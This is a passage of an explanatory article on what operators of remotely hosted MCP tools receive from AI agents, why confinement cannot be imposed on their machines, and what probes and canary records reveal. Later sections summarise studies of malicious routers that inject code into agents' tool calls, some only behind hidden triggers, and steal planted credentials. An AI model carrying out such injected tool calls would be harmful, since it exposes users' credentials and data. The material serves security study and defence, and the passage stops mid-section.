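# Remotely Hosted Tools for AI Agents: What Can Replace Confinement When the Operator Runs the Machine

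## What a hosted tool receives and what its user can see

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out through other software. Its tools are the pieces of software it can use, such as a web search, a calendar, a database query, or a program that checks contracts. In a tool call, the model writes a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs (the "arguments"), a program outside the model runs the tool, and the result returns to the model as text.

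The common standard for finding and calling tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The project's July 2026 release announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client is the software on the user's side that runs the agent and sends its tool calls. The specification divides this software into a "host" application and the "clients" inside it, one per connection, but "client" here covers both because the division doesn't affect where data goes. The server is the program that offers tools and answers calls, and it can be either a local process or a remote service (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026).

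A local tool runs on the user's own computer. The user can cut off its network access, restrict the files it opens, watch its traffic and keep a copy of the exact program. A hosted tool runs on a server that someone else controls, and the client reaches it over the network. Its operator, the company or person who runs it, controls the code, the logs and the storage. Some local tools mainly pass their inputs to a remote service, and they are effectively hosted tools for whatever they pass on.

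The client itself may run on a vendor's computers. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT connects to remote MCP servers and needs a special tunnel to reach one on a private network. The vendor of such an agent can see what the agent receives. But the user chose that vendor and deals with it directly, so the vendor counts as part of the user's side, and the operators of hosted tools are additional parties.

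Security engineers have long used confinement for programs that handle secrets but aren't fully trusted. Confinement means running a program so that it cannot pass its caller's data to anyone but the caller. This requires control of the machine, which belongs to the operator when a tool is hosted. The user has to rely on substitutes such as special hardware, encryption, contracts and audits. Judging any of these requires first knowing what the operator receives.

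### One call from start to finish

Suppose a law firm uses an agent to help with an unannounced merger. A lawyer asks the agent whether the firm's client could still back out if the regulators are slow. The agent can use a clause checker, a hosted tool that reads contracts and flags risky terms.

The client first asks the server for its list of tools. The operator writes each entry, which has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The client adds the entries to the model's context (the text it takes as input), and the model uses them to identify which tools are available, such as a clause checker, and what each is for.

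Next the model writes the arguments, which effectively settles what will be disclosed, though nothing has been sent yet. MCP is meant to give servers only the context they need and keep the full conversation on the user's side. The protocol does not send the conversation to the server automatically, but it also does not stop the model from copying any part of it into an argument, and a clause checker needs the whole contract anyway. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tools, advises clients to show the inputs to the user before sending them, as a guard against leaks. That works well for a city name in a weather query, but few lawyers will read a ninety-page draft in a confirmation window.

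The client then sends the call as a web request. The example below follows the format in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026). The companies and figures are invented, the long text runs over several lines to make it easier to read, and the letters on the right mark the confidential items.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
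Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...                    <- A
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: check_clauses
Mcp-Param-Matter: 2291-HALDEN                          <- B

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_clauses",
    "arguments": {
      "matter": "2291-HALDEN",                         <- B
      "document": "MERGER AGREEMENT, DRAFT 4.
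         Halden Freight will acquire Orrin Cold Storage <- C
         for $412 million in cash ... (88 more pages)", <- D
      "question": "Can Halden walk away if the
         antitrust review runs past 31 March?" },       <- E
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
         { "name": "FirmAssistant", "version": "3.2" },
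      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {} } } }
```

| Mark | Item | Why it is confidential |
|---|---|---|
| A | Access token | Anyone who copies it can call the checker in the firm's name until it expires |
| B | Matter number | It names one party and ties together every call the firm makes on this deal |
| C | Names of the two companies | The existence of the talks is itself a secret, and one that could move a share price |
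| D | Price and the rest of the draft | A rival bidder or a trader could use them at once |
| E | The question | It shows whose side the firm is on and what worries its client |

The access token is a credential that identifies the caller. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but where a server uses it, the client must attach the token to every request. A separate authorization server, sometimes controlled by another company, issues the token, and the operator's server must check that the token was issued for that server. These rules protect the operator's service from unauthorized callers but place no limit on the operator. The operator also learns from the token which customer is calling.

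Item B appears twice because the operator of the imagined checker marked it to be copied into the request's headers, where load balancers and other intermediaries can read it without opening the body. The specification advises operators against marking sensitive inputs such as this one, but a client that follows the specification must copy any input that is marked.

Encryption protects the request from eavesdroppers only until it reaches the operator's machine, which decrypts it, reads the draft as plain text and runs whatever code the operator has installed. Under the specification, a server that needs more information returns a result of the type "input required", and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached, sending the draft a second time. The client must also resend the request, including the draft, if the connection breaks before the reply is complete.

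Finally, the tool's reply, perhaps a list of six risky clauses with quotations from the draft, enters the model's context. The model can then copy it into the arguments of its next call, which may go to a different operator. In a post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session and cannot be judged from any single server.

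### The revision of 28 July 2026

The sample request reflects a July 2026 change to the standard. Previously, a client had to open a session with a server before it could call a tool, and an operator with several machines had to send each client back to the same machine or keep a shared store of sessions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes, begins with the removal of these sessions and the opening handshake. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, and normally the client's name, so any of the operator's machines can answer it. The headers with the method and tool name are now required, and tool lists include how long a client may treat them as fresh. The authorization rules for checking which server issued a credential also became stricter.

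The project calls the new design "stateless", which could easily mislead a law firm because the word describes only the protocol. The operator's application may still keep as much information as the operator chooses, and the release announcement explains how developers can carry information from one call to the next. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, a practitioner's account, argues that the revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to the endpoints and their developers. But the protocol had already done little to enforce the confidentiality of a document such as a draft merger agreement. The specification's overview page, from Model Context Protocol, calls for user consent and data privacy but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

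The July revision is still current. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced a move to two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, and the target date for the next release is 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Three versions of the clause checker

Services differ in how much the operator needs to do with the draft, and three versions of the checker cover most of that range.

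The computing version receives a draft, identifies the risky clauses and returns a list of them. The service could then delete every trace of the draft without affecting how it works, but it may not do so.

The storing version has to keep the document because the firm wants to upload draft 4 today, compare it with draft 5 next week and ask questions in between. Since MCP no longer has sessions, the server keeps the text in the operator's storage and returns a handle, a string such as "doc_7f3a", which the model includes in later calls. Under the specification's guidance, the operator should state the retention policy in the tool's description, for instance that shopping baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity, so the firm is relying on the operator's own statement about deletion.

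In the forwarding version, the operator may send the draft to another company's language model because it has none of its own, or send extracts to a legal database for comparison. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) allows a server to call other services, but requires it to use a separate token for them and not pass along the one it received from the client. This is sound practice against stolen credentials, but it also means that the other company deals with the operator as its customer and may never learn that the law firm exists.

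### Who is behind the address

The firm's client knows the checker as one web address, but several parties may be involved in running it. The operator is the one the firm has heard of. The cloud host owns the machines the operator rents, and may be a very large company or a small specialist. Manufact, which is quoted in the July announcement, hosts thousands of MCP servers for its customers. Subcontractors do jobs for the operator such as running the language model, storing backups or collecting error reports. Analytics is another such job, and is easy to overlook. Paul D'Ambra, a product engineer quoted in the same announcement, welcomed the stateless design because it makes it easier to add analytics to customers' MCP servers and show how people use the tools. An analytics company also receives some data, and how much depends on how the operator has set up the analytics.

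The firm may have found the tool in a directory, but the directory's publisher usually plays no part in running the tool. Anthropic's directory lists tools from outside developers, with labels showing how far Anthropic has reviewed them. Anthropic tells users that it does not run those developers' servers or control how they handle data. OpenAI makes business customers responsible for vetting the servers they connect.

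### What the user can and cannot see

From its own side of the connection, the firm can observe:

- the tool's name, description and input schema, all in the operator's words;
- the address, and with it whoever controls that domain name;
- the request its own client sent, if the client keeps a log, as the specification recommends;
- the reply, and how long it took to arrive.

The reply will often include a name and version number for the server, but the operator supplies this text, and nothing ties it to the program that did the work. Under the specification, clients are likewise to treat a tool's annotations (labels such as "read-only") as untrusted unless they trust the server.

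Out of the firm's sight are:

- the logs, which may hold the full request, token included;
- further copies in backups, caches, crash reports or a set of training data;
- which of the operator's employees, or the cloud host's, can open any of these, and whether they have;
- onward transfer to subcontractors, buyers of data or a court that has asked for it;
- the version of the code that handled the draft.

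The computing, storing and forwarding versions can look identical from the client, because all three take a document and return a list of clauses. An operator can therefore advertise the computing version and run the forwarding one. Response time reveals little, since a slow answer could mean either that the contract is long or that the server sent it to another company. The July revision standardized the names of some tracing fields. According to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*, these fields let a trace follow a call through the server to whatever the server calls downstream. The trace can help an honest operator find a fault, but it contains only the steps that the operator's software reports, so a dishonest operator can leave some out.

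What the firm learns about a hosted tool also goes out of date without notice. A local program stays the same until someone installs an update, and the user can compare the new file with the old one. The operator of a hosted tool can replace the program between two calls without changing anything on the client. If several machines share the work, two calls a second apart may run on different versions.

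Some clients guard against part of this. In company workspaces, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of a server's tools and inputs, and changes apply only after an administrator has reviewed them. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft similarly advises keeping a registry of approved tool definitions and raising an alarm when one changes. These checks catch a clause checker whose definition changes to ask for the client's bank details. But because they only compare definitions, they miss an operator who starts keeping every draft without changing the definition of "check_clauses".

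## Why the user cannot impose confinement on someone else's machine

To stop an operator from keeping a draft, something has to restrict the program while it runs. Computer scientists worked out the requirements for this back when many customers shared one large machine. Lampson (1973) named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* and set out rules for solving it.

### The confinement problem

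The problem has three parties. The customer is a program that hands over data to get some work done. The service is the program that does the work, and the owner is whoever the service belongs to. In the merger example, these are the law firm's agent software, the clause checker and the operator. The service may be proprietary, so the customer cannot expect to read its code.

Lampson describes two ways a service can injure its customer. It may do the job badly, or it may leak the customer's input to the service's owner. A customer who gets a wrong answer can use it to claim restitution, but a leak generally leaves no sign. For example, if the checker overlooks a termination clause, the firm will have the faulty list on file when the deal goes bad, but if the operator sells the draft to a hedge fund, the list the firm gets back will be unaffected.

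The note numbers its examples of leaks from 0 to 6. All of them have counterparts on a modern server.

| No. | How the service leaks | A counterpart for the clause checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next calls | The server holds the draft in memory until the operator reads it out |
| 1 | It writes to a permanent file in its owner's directory | A request log |
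| 2 | It creates a temporary file that its owner reads in time | A cache or a crash report |
| 3 | It sends a message to a process that its owner controls | A copy sent to an analytics service |
| 4 | It encodes data in the bill | A usage charge whose last digits carry part of the price |
| 5 | It opens and closes a file that its owner's program is also trying to open | A lock on a shared database record |
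| 6 | It varies its load on the machine while another program measures the slowdown | The same, between two programs on one rented server |

Leak 5 works even if the service may only read files. When the service holds a file open, the owner's program fails to open it for writing, and that failure counts as a 1. Two more files act as clocks, so each side can tell when a bit is ready and when it has arrived. Leak 6 is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the service has some effect on the machine, however small. Lampson called channels like Leak 6 covert, because nobody intended them to carry information.

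To prevent these leaks, a confined program may not preserve anything from one call to the next. If it also makes no calls on other programs, it cannot leak. But then it can't do much, because even a request to read a file goes through the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs other programs and shares out the machine. Leaks 5 and 6 exploit such requests. Lampson therefore relaxed the ban on calls. Under "transitivity", a confined program may call programs that the customer trusts, and any other program it calls must also be confined. The customer has to trust the supervisor, since nothing could confine it.

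Two further rules apply. "Masking" lets the caller determine everything the program puts into the bill and the covert channels. Lampson conceded that it seems absurd for customers to set their own bills, but with industrial purchase orders the customer computes the price from published terms, and the vendor can reject the order. "Enforcement" requires the supervisor to make the program follow the caller's specifications, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. This can be inefficient, and a customer who can accept a small leak may prefer to limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

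Confinement has never been perfect in practice. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013), a survey written forty years later, still found the problem far from solved, especially for covert channels. Confinement can also slow work down. The survey describes Storage Capsules, a research system that cuts a virtual machine off from the network while the user works on secret files, and that slowed a test build of a web server by as much as 38%. Still, a firm that runs the clause checker on its own computer can close the wide channels, such as files and network messages, and the remaining ones take some ingenuity to use.

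### The argument

Being confined, Lampson remarked, is "not an intrinsic property of a program". It is a constraint that something else imposes when the program runs. The same copy of the clause checker is confined on a laptop whose operating system denies it files and network, and unconfined on a server that allows it both. The case against confining a hosted tool follows from this:

1. Whoever controls the machine decides whether a program on it runs confined.
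2. The operator controls the machine on which a hosted tool runs.
3. The operator is also the party to which the tool would leak.
4. So the user cannot confine the tool, and the one party that could is the party that confinement is supposed to keep out.

Premise 1 means that reading the code isn't enough. Even if an operator publishes the checker's source and no line of it stores a draft, the operating system underneath could still copy every request.

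Premise 2 needs a qualification, because many operators rent their machines from a cloud host, which then controls the lowest layer. But the host works for the operator, which chooses what to install and log, and the host has probably never heard of the law firm. Renting therefore adds a party that may be able to read the draft, without giving the firm anyone to enforce confinement on its behalf. Crowell and colleagues repeat a related complaint about cloud computing, that only the provider can detect timing leaks between its customers and it usually has little incentive to.

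A hosted tool differs from the systems of 1973 on Premise 3. In Lampson's examples, the owner has a directory and processes on the shared machine like any other user, and the supervisor belongs to neither side. In *Making Computers Keep Secrets*, an MIT dissertation, Rotenberg (1973) designed a public "computer utility" on which companies could lease out proprietary programs, and divided the powers of its administrators as a check on them. Rotenberg wrote that with existing technology, users could not protect the data they gave a service from theft unless they controlled the computer that provided it.

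With a hosted tool, the operator both owns the service and runs the computing center. It has no need for the subtle leaks at the bottom of the table, such as signaling through disk activity, because it can read the same data in a log file. The firm can still ask the operator to follow the rules by keeping nothing and calling no other program, and the operator can agree, but the firm controls no supervisor that could enforce the agreement.

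An operator can still confine somebody else's program. If the checker depends on another company's language model, the operator could run that model on its own server with the network cut off, which would keep the draft from the other company. This would be real confinement, but the operator would have imposed it, and the firm would have only the operator's word that it exists. The argument also doesn't imply that any particular operator leaks drafts.

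### Firewalls and sandboxes on the client

Software for restricting tools does exist, some of it specifically for MCP. ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, puts each local server in a container and by default lets it reach only the hosts and ports in its permission profile, according to Stacklok's *Network isolation*. (A server that comes without a profile gets a default one that allows all ordinary web traffic, so even here the user may have some work to do.)

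This is close to what Lampson wanted, with the user's own operating system as the supervisor, but it works only on the user's computer. The network settings do not apply to remote MCP servers, which Stacklok describes as outside ToolHive's control. Likewise, when Docker's *MCP gateway* is given the address of a remote endpoint, it only connects to a server that is already running somewhere else.

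A firewall around the agent is still useful because it can limit the agent to a short list of approved tools, which keeps a draft from going to an unknown address. But once the firm adds the clause checker to that list, the firewall must let the draft through for the tool to work, and it cannot control what happens to the draft after that.

### Checking a sealed program without reading it

Two operating systems let a customer confine a program without seeing its code. Both use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that a program must hold to reach anything outside itself. A program without a capability for the network, for example, cannot use it.

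KeyKOS, which had been running commercial applications since 1983, called its capabilities "keys" and produced programs from "factories". *Computer security system* (Hardy, 1986), the patent on the idea, describes how a builder installs a program in a factory and seals it. After that, the builder holds only a key for requesting the program's services, the same kind that customers get. The patent also claims kernel functions that let a customer check whether a factory contains any "non-sensory" keys, meaning keys through which data could get out.

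*Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, describes a case much like the clause checker. One party owns a secret algorithm and wants others to use it but not copy it. Another owns secret data and wants to run the algorithm on it without revealing the data. The algorithm's owner puts it in a factory and hands out keys to the factory. The data's owner then uses a factory of his own to inspect it. If the algorithm's factory contains a key to its builder's storage, where copies of the data could accumulate, the inspection finds that key and the factory does not pass. KeyKOS stores keys apart from ordinary data, so the inspection only has to check where the keys are stored.

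If the factory passes, it creates a fresh instance of the program in storage that belongs to the customer, so KeyKOS can drop the ban on memory. The program may keep data from earlier calls because the data stays in the customer's storage and the program has no key leading back to the builder. A version of the clause checker that stores data could therefore run confined.

EROS, a later system, used a "constructor" for the same job. In *The EROS Constructor*, a mailing-list message, Shapiro (2005) explains that before starting a program, the customer asks the constructor whether a new instance would have any way to reach the outside, apart from what the customer gives it. The constructor can answer yes or no immediately. The customer has reason to believe the answer because the constructor is system code, not the program developer's, and another piece of system code, the "metaconstructor",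 can confirm that a given constructor is genuine. The customer got access to the metaconstructor from the system itself when the account was set up. The chain of trust ends there, and in Shapiro's view, anyone who doesn't trust it shouldn't be running EROS. An attacker can break the chain by getting the customer to use both a fake metaconstructor and a fake constructor.

That attack would take no effort on a hosted tool. The operator supplies the whole machine, so the constructor's answer and the metaconstructor's confirmation would both reach the firm as text from the operator's server.

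Even on a machine that everyone trusts, the guarantee of confinement depends on a fair amount of code. KeyKOS needed 25,000 lines in the kernel and another 25,000 outside it, and Rajunas and colleagues conceded that programs could still signal to each other using the system clock. Shapiro (2004) reported that the confinement mechanism in EROS had been verified, but that its implementation had not been and would not be.

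In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro describe a method for confining programs that arrive as code and start in an environment the customer controls. They expressly do not offer it for a service that is already running. They illustrate the difference with a calculator made before wireless. A buyer who distrusts the manufacturer can still type in financial figures, because the calculator visibly has no wires coming out of it. If the manufacturer offers the same calculations on a website, the customer cannot tell what the program is already connected to.

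The firm could ask the operator for a sealed copy of the checker to run in-house. If the operator agreed, the checker would no longer be a hosted tool and the problem would go away. But as Miller (2006) points out in *Robust Composition*, an operator that wants to keep its code secret will only send it to a platform it trusts to keep the secret. If no platform satisfies both sides, the factory cannot run.

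### Capabilities between machines

Miller's dissertation also covers the harder case, in which the customer and the service are on separate machines and neither side trusts the other's machine. It presents the programming language E and a protocol, Pluribus, that uses cryptography to extend capabilities across a network. An object on one machine can call an object on another only if it has received an unforgeable reference to that object.

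The law firm could use this to give the checker less access. Instead of a password to its document store, it could send a reference to the one draft, routed through a small forwarding object that the firm can switch off. If the forwarding object runs on the firm's own machine, the firm can be confident that the switch works. If it runs elsewhere, a network failure might block the switch-off order, so Miller has the object disable itself when it loses contact.

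All of this governs what the remote machine can reach, but does not affect text it has already read. Miller writes, "To each machine, all other machines are uncontrolled subjects." Pluribus cannot reveal what protections another machine uses internally or which other machines it is in contact with. Since an open network carries only bits, a machine that holds a secret can always send it on, whether the secret is a merger price or a private key.

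Narrow references help most when a tool needs little access. For a tool that adds one calendar entry, a reference that allows only that removes most of the exposure. The clause checker needs the entire contract, so even the narrowest reference exposes all of it, and revoking access later doesn't delete any copy the operator has already made.

### A machine that the operator does not fully control

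Premise 2 holds for ordinary servers, but hardware could change that. If part of the operator's machine enforced rules that the operator could not alter, the operator would no longer decide how the program runs. Miller considered this in 2006 and thought that tamper-detecting hardware, which attests to distant parties what it is running, seemed to allow forms of security that cryptography alone cannot provide. But machines that rely on one another's attestations share a single point of failure, so Miller counted them as one centralized platform. A user who accepts such an attestation is relying on the hardware and its maker.

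Keeping the operator out of the machine's memory also doesn't by itself confine the program, which the operator supplies and which could still send data out. *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions* (Sinha, Costa and colleagues, 2016) describes processor features that let an application keep its code and data confidential on a hostile host, but adds that it remains hard to verify automatically that an application does so. Something inside the hardware would have to enforce Lampson's rules on the operator's program. Covert channels would matter again, since an operator who can no longer read the log has a reason to look for them.

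### Four questions for any substitute

On an ordinary server, then, the firm has to choose among substitutes for confinement. These do such different things that they are hard to compare, but four questions help with the comparison.

1. What does it do about a leak? A substitute can prevent a leak, detect it, deter the operator from it, or compensate the user afterwards. Rotenberg's design shows how prevention and detection come apart: it could not keep a cleverly written program from signalling a secret through the timing of its actions, but it could detect the signalling, and the operating system could then halt the program. Deterrence and compensation depend on detection more than they seem to, because a leak seldom leaves evidence.

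2. Against whom does it work? The operator as a company is the obvious party, but a curious employee, the cloud host, a subcontractor or an intruder could also take the draft. A measure that keeps the cloud host from reading memory may do nothing about the operator.

3. Whom must the user trust? Miller prefers the word "rely", because it describes an objective situation: a program that needs some component to behave correctly is vulnerable to that component, whatever anyone feels about it. The answer may be a chip maker, an auditor or a court. If it is the operator, the substitute gives no protection against the operator. A promise of deletion in the tool's description fails on this ground, though it may still be true.

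4. For which versions of the tool does it work? A substitute that suits the computing version of the checker may fail for the storing or forwarding version.

On a machine that both sides trust, the KeyKOS factory prevents ordinary leaks but leaves some timing channels open. It protects the user from the program's owner, but not from the people who administer the machine, whom Miller counts as part of the platform. The user relies on them and on some 50,000 lines of code. The computing and storing versions of the checker could run this way. The forwarding version could too, but only if the user approved a "hole", the KeyKOS term for a key that leads outside. The user would then have to trust whatever is at the other end.

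## What outsiders can find out about an operator's conduct

The law firm can't watch the clause checker's operator at work, but outsiders can still learn something about the operator's conduct. Researchers send test requests to thousands of servers and study the replies. A suspicious user can plant a fake record and wait to see whether anyone uses it. Some leaks become public, often after a break-in. How much any of this reveals depends on whether the misconduct leaves evidence outside the operator's machines.

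### Probing servers from outside

A probe is a test request from someone with no special access to the server. In a very large probing effort, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for advertising in hosted tools' replies. An ad here is a paid item, such as a sponsored product at the top of a shopping tool's results or a link that earns the operator a commission.

The researchers gathered the addresses of MCP servers from directories, package registries, certificate logs and configuration files on GitHub. In November 2026 they sent an opening handshake, without credentials, to 332,130 remote endpoints (web addresses where a server should answer). Of these, 101,363 completed the handshake and listed what they offered, while 159,724 required credentials. The remaining 71,000 or so failed for other reasons. Some of them may have failed only because they follow the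 July revision of MCP, which dropped this handshake.

Next, the researchers called only the tools that seemed to just read data, judging by the operator's label or a verb in the tool's name. They got usable results from 214,186 tools on 79,892 servers and searched the results and the tools' descriptions for signs of paid content.

The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that had opened. They then checked each ad for five disclosure elements based on American and European rules: a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship, and a separation from unpaid results. Of the ads, 42.2% had none of the five elements, and only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. Outsiders were therefore able to detect conduct by operators that users would probably want to know about.

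The ads also changed with the query. When the researchers repeated a query, they got almost the same ads, but when they changed the topic or added an intention to buy, the overlap fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A commission link attached to an ordinary search result changes whenever the result does, so this doesn't prove that operators profile their users.

Much of the evidence still came from the operators. For 353 of the 579 servers with evidence of ads, the only evidence is tool descriptions and similar text that the operator chose to write. Another 142 disclosed ads in that text and also had ads in their replies. On the remaining 84, the researchers found ads in the replies without confirming any in the description.

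The researchers had the same problem establishing who places the ads. For 41.7% of the ads from remote servers, they could not tell who had inserted them. They also examined downloadable MCP packages and attributed the ads in 49 of them to the packages' operators. In 27 of these, the code itself adds the paid item. The other 22 pass along links from the operator's back end, which outsiders can't inspect, so the researchers relied mostly on operators' statements for those.

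An ad is also much easier to detect than a leak. It has to reach the client to earn any money, so the client can find it in the reply. A copy of the merger draft can go from the operator's server to a buyer without passing through the client again. Pouryousef and colleagues left to future work the question of whether ad-serving operators forward users' data to third parties. The method they used for ads would not detect such forwarding.

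### Servers that strangers cannot test

Credential requirements also limit probing. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to run a security scanner on servers from two public registries. Of 179 endpoints, 76 were reachable, and 63 of those required credentials for scanning. Six more failed to connect properly, leaving seven to scan. All seven passed, but Sohail acknowledges that this is very weak evidence about servers in general.

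The figure of 63 out of 76 is also shaky. The data date from June 2025, and 150 of the 179 endpoints came from Smithery, a commercial platform that puts a login in front of the servers it hosts. Only ten of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry required credentials. The November 2026 census is a better guide because it is much larger. In that census, about 61% of endpoints required credentials, counting only those that either did so or completed the handshake.

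Sohail calls this a tradeoff between security and observability, because requiring a login blocks inspectors as well as intruders. A customer can log in and test the tool, but the operator then knows which account is testing it, and the customer still sees only the tool's replies.

### What a probe can establish about security

Probes work best on the narrower question of whether a stranger can get at data on the operator's server. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, identified 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication. Most of the open servers they checked at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, where anyone who connected could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names,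 email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

The researchers also examined servers that use OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. They tested 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers in their data and found at least one flaw in each. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked information or a stolen account. The 119 were the servers that let clients register automatically and that the team could test from start to finish, so the result may not hold for servers with stricter access controls.

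In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested how servers behave when someone calls their tools. Over four rounds of scanning in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers, tested 414 and documented 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, though some of these used other protection, such as a fixed key. Padilla's scanner also flagged 18 servers for exposing credentials or internal settings.

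Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 193 were absent from the next, three days later. Some may have been down only briefly, but a test result from last week could easily describe a service that no longer exists. This would be a serious problem for the law firm, because an operator that has shut down its clause checker may still have the drafts and may no longer answer questions about them.

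All of this is evidence about the operator's defenses against other people. Zhou and colleagues assume that the server itself has not been compromised, and ask how an outside attacker could get past the login. Padilla likewise considers an outsider without credentials. A bad result is strong evidence against trusting a tool, because an operator that lets strangers read its records is exposing them whatever its intentions. A good result is much weaker evidence in the operator's favor, because the clause checker's owner could read every draft even if its login system were excellent.

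### Planting records

A canary is a unique fake record or credential, planted so that any use of it reveals a leak. The firm could draft an agreement for an invented merger and include login details for a document store set up for this purpose. If it sends the draft only to the clause checker and somebody later tries the login, the details must have leaked somewhere along that route. A different login for each operator would narrow down the source. The firm can detect the misuse without seeing inside the operator's server, because the login attempt happens at the document store, which the firm can watch.

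Some of the best field data on canaries come from routers, also called relays. A router forwards an agent's requests to companies that provide language models and returns the answers, often at a lower price than the official service. Like the operator of a hosted tool, a router's operator receives the user's data as plain text on a machine that the user can't inspect, although a router isn't a hosted tool in the sense used here.

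For *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from online storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed walkthrough of the paper, they ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated test environment and carried out every tool call the router returned. The routers had access to the researchers' Amazon cloud (AWS) credentials and the key to a small cryptocurrency wallet.

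| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code inserted into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Insertion hidden behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Planted AWS credential used | 0 | 17 |
| Planted wallet emptied | 0 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues counted an AWS credential only if someone used it after it had passed through the router, which gives 17 routers. A later paper, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), gives 18, apparently because it also counts the router that emptied the wallet.

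The sample of 28 paid routers is too small to show whether paid routers in general leave credentials alone. If they misused credentials at the same rate as free ones, about 4%, a sample of that size would still contain no cases roughly 30% of the time. The sample also comes from the cheap end of the market, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and leaves out the routers that large companies arrange privately.

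In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys. Other people's traffic began to flow through them, including 440 coding sessions that exposed 99 credentials. Users choose only the first router in such a chain and don't see the later ones, so the people behind these sessions had little way of knowing that their data had reached researchers. The onward transfer came to light only because the researchers published a paper about it. Users of the clause checker's forwarding version don't see later recipients either.

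### The arithmetic of canaries

Suppose that someone visibly misuses each planted record with probability u, independently of the others. A single record then goes untouched with probability 1 − u, and all n records go untouched with probability (1 − u)^n. The chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − u)^n

| Chance of visible misuse per record (u) | 10 records | 100 records | 300 records |
|---|---|---|---|
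| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

A handful of canaries will probably catch an operator whose data gets misused all the time, but rare misuse takes hundreds of them. (This detection probability also matters for deterrence, since a penalty worries an operator less if nobody is likely to find out.)

The independence assumption is optimistic when all the records go to one operator, because a single rule for filtering out suspicious-looking companies could make a hundred invented mergers all fail. It is more plausible when stolen data goes to different buyers, who might well act independently.

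The same calculation applies to a whole market. Suppose a researcher plants one record with each of 300 randomly chosen services and gets no alarms. If 1% of all services visibly misused such records, the chance of getting no alarms would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of visible misuse is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of services tested.

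The rate of visible misuse is the share of services that misuse the data multiplied by the chance that misuse sets off the alarm. If half of all misuse sets off the alarm, 300 silent canaries are consistent with up to 2% of services misusing data. If only a tenth does, the share could be as high as 10%. If none does, it could be anything up to 100%.

An untriggered canary is not evidence against that last case, silent copying, because an operator may keep the draft or pass it around without anyone trying the fake login.

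The chance of an alarm also depends on the kind of data. A thief has to use a stolen cloud credential to profit from it, and that use can show up in the owner's account. But a trader who learns that Halden is about to pay $412 million for Orrin can buy shares through an ordinary broker, and none of the firm's systems will record the trade. Canaries are therefore better at detecting leaked credentials than leaked business secrets, though the firm may care most about the secrets.

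This arithmetic also doesn't account for selective misuse. One router in the study inserted malicious code only after it had handled 50 requests. Another did so only when the agent appeared to be running without human approval on Rust or Go projects. A tester who sent ten requests to the first router would have found nothing, and repeating the test from 300 new accounts might not have helped either. The researchers could observe only the triggers that their own tests activated, and they warn that the routers may have had others.

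An operator can recognize a test in many ways. The account may be new, the companies in the contract may not exist, and the access token identifies the customer. A canary inside real work is harder to spot. The firm might therefore do better to put a fake login in the appendix of a genuine draft than to invent a whole merger, though it would then have to send the operator that draft.

### A study that found nothing malicious

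For *What the Middleman Delivers*, published in November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They sent harmless requests for code and setup instructions, without planting canaries, and checked whether anything malicious had been added to the answers. They confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses over two rounds. If the responses count as independent draws, this negative result puts the true rate of confirmable insertions below 0.09% with 95% confidence.

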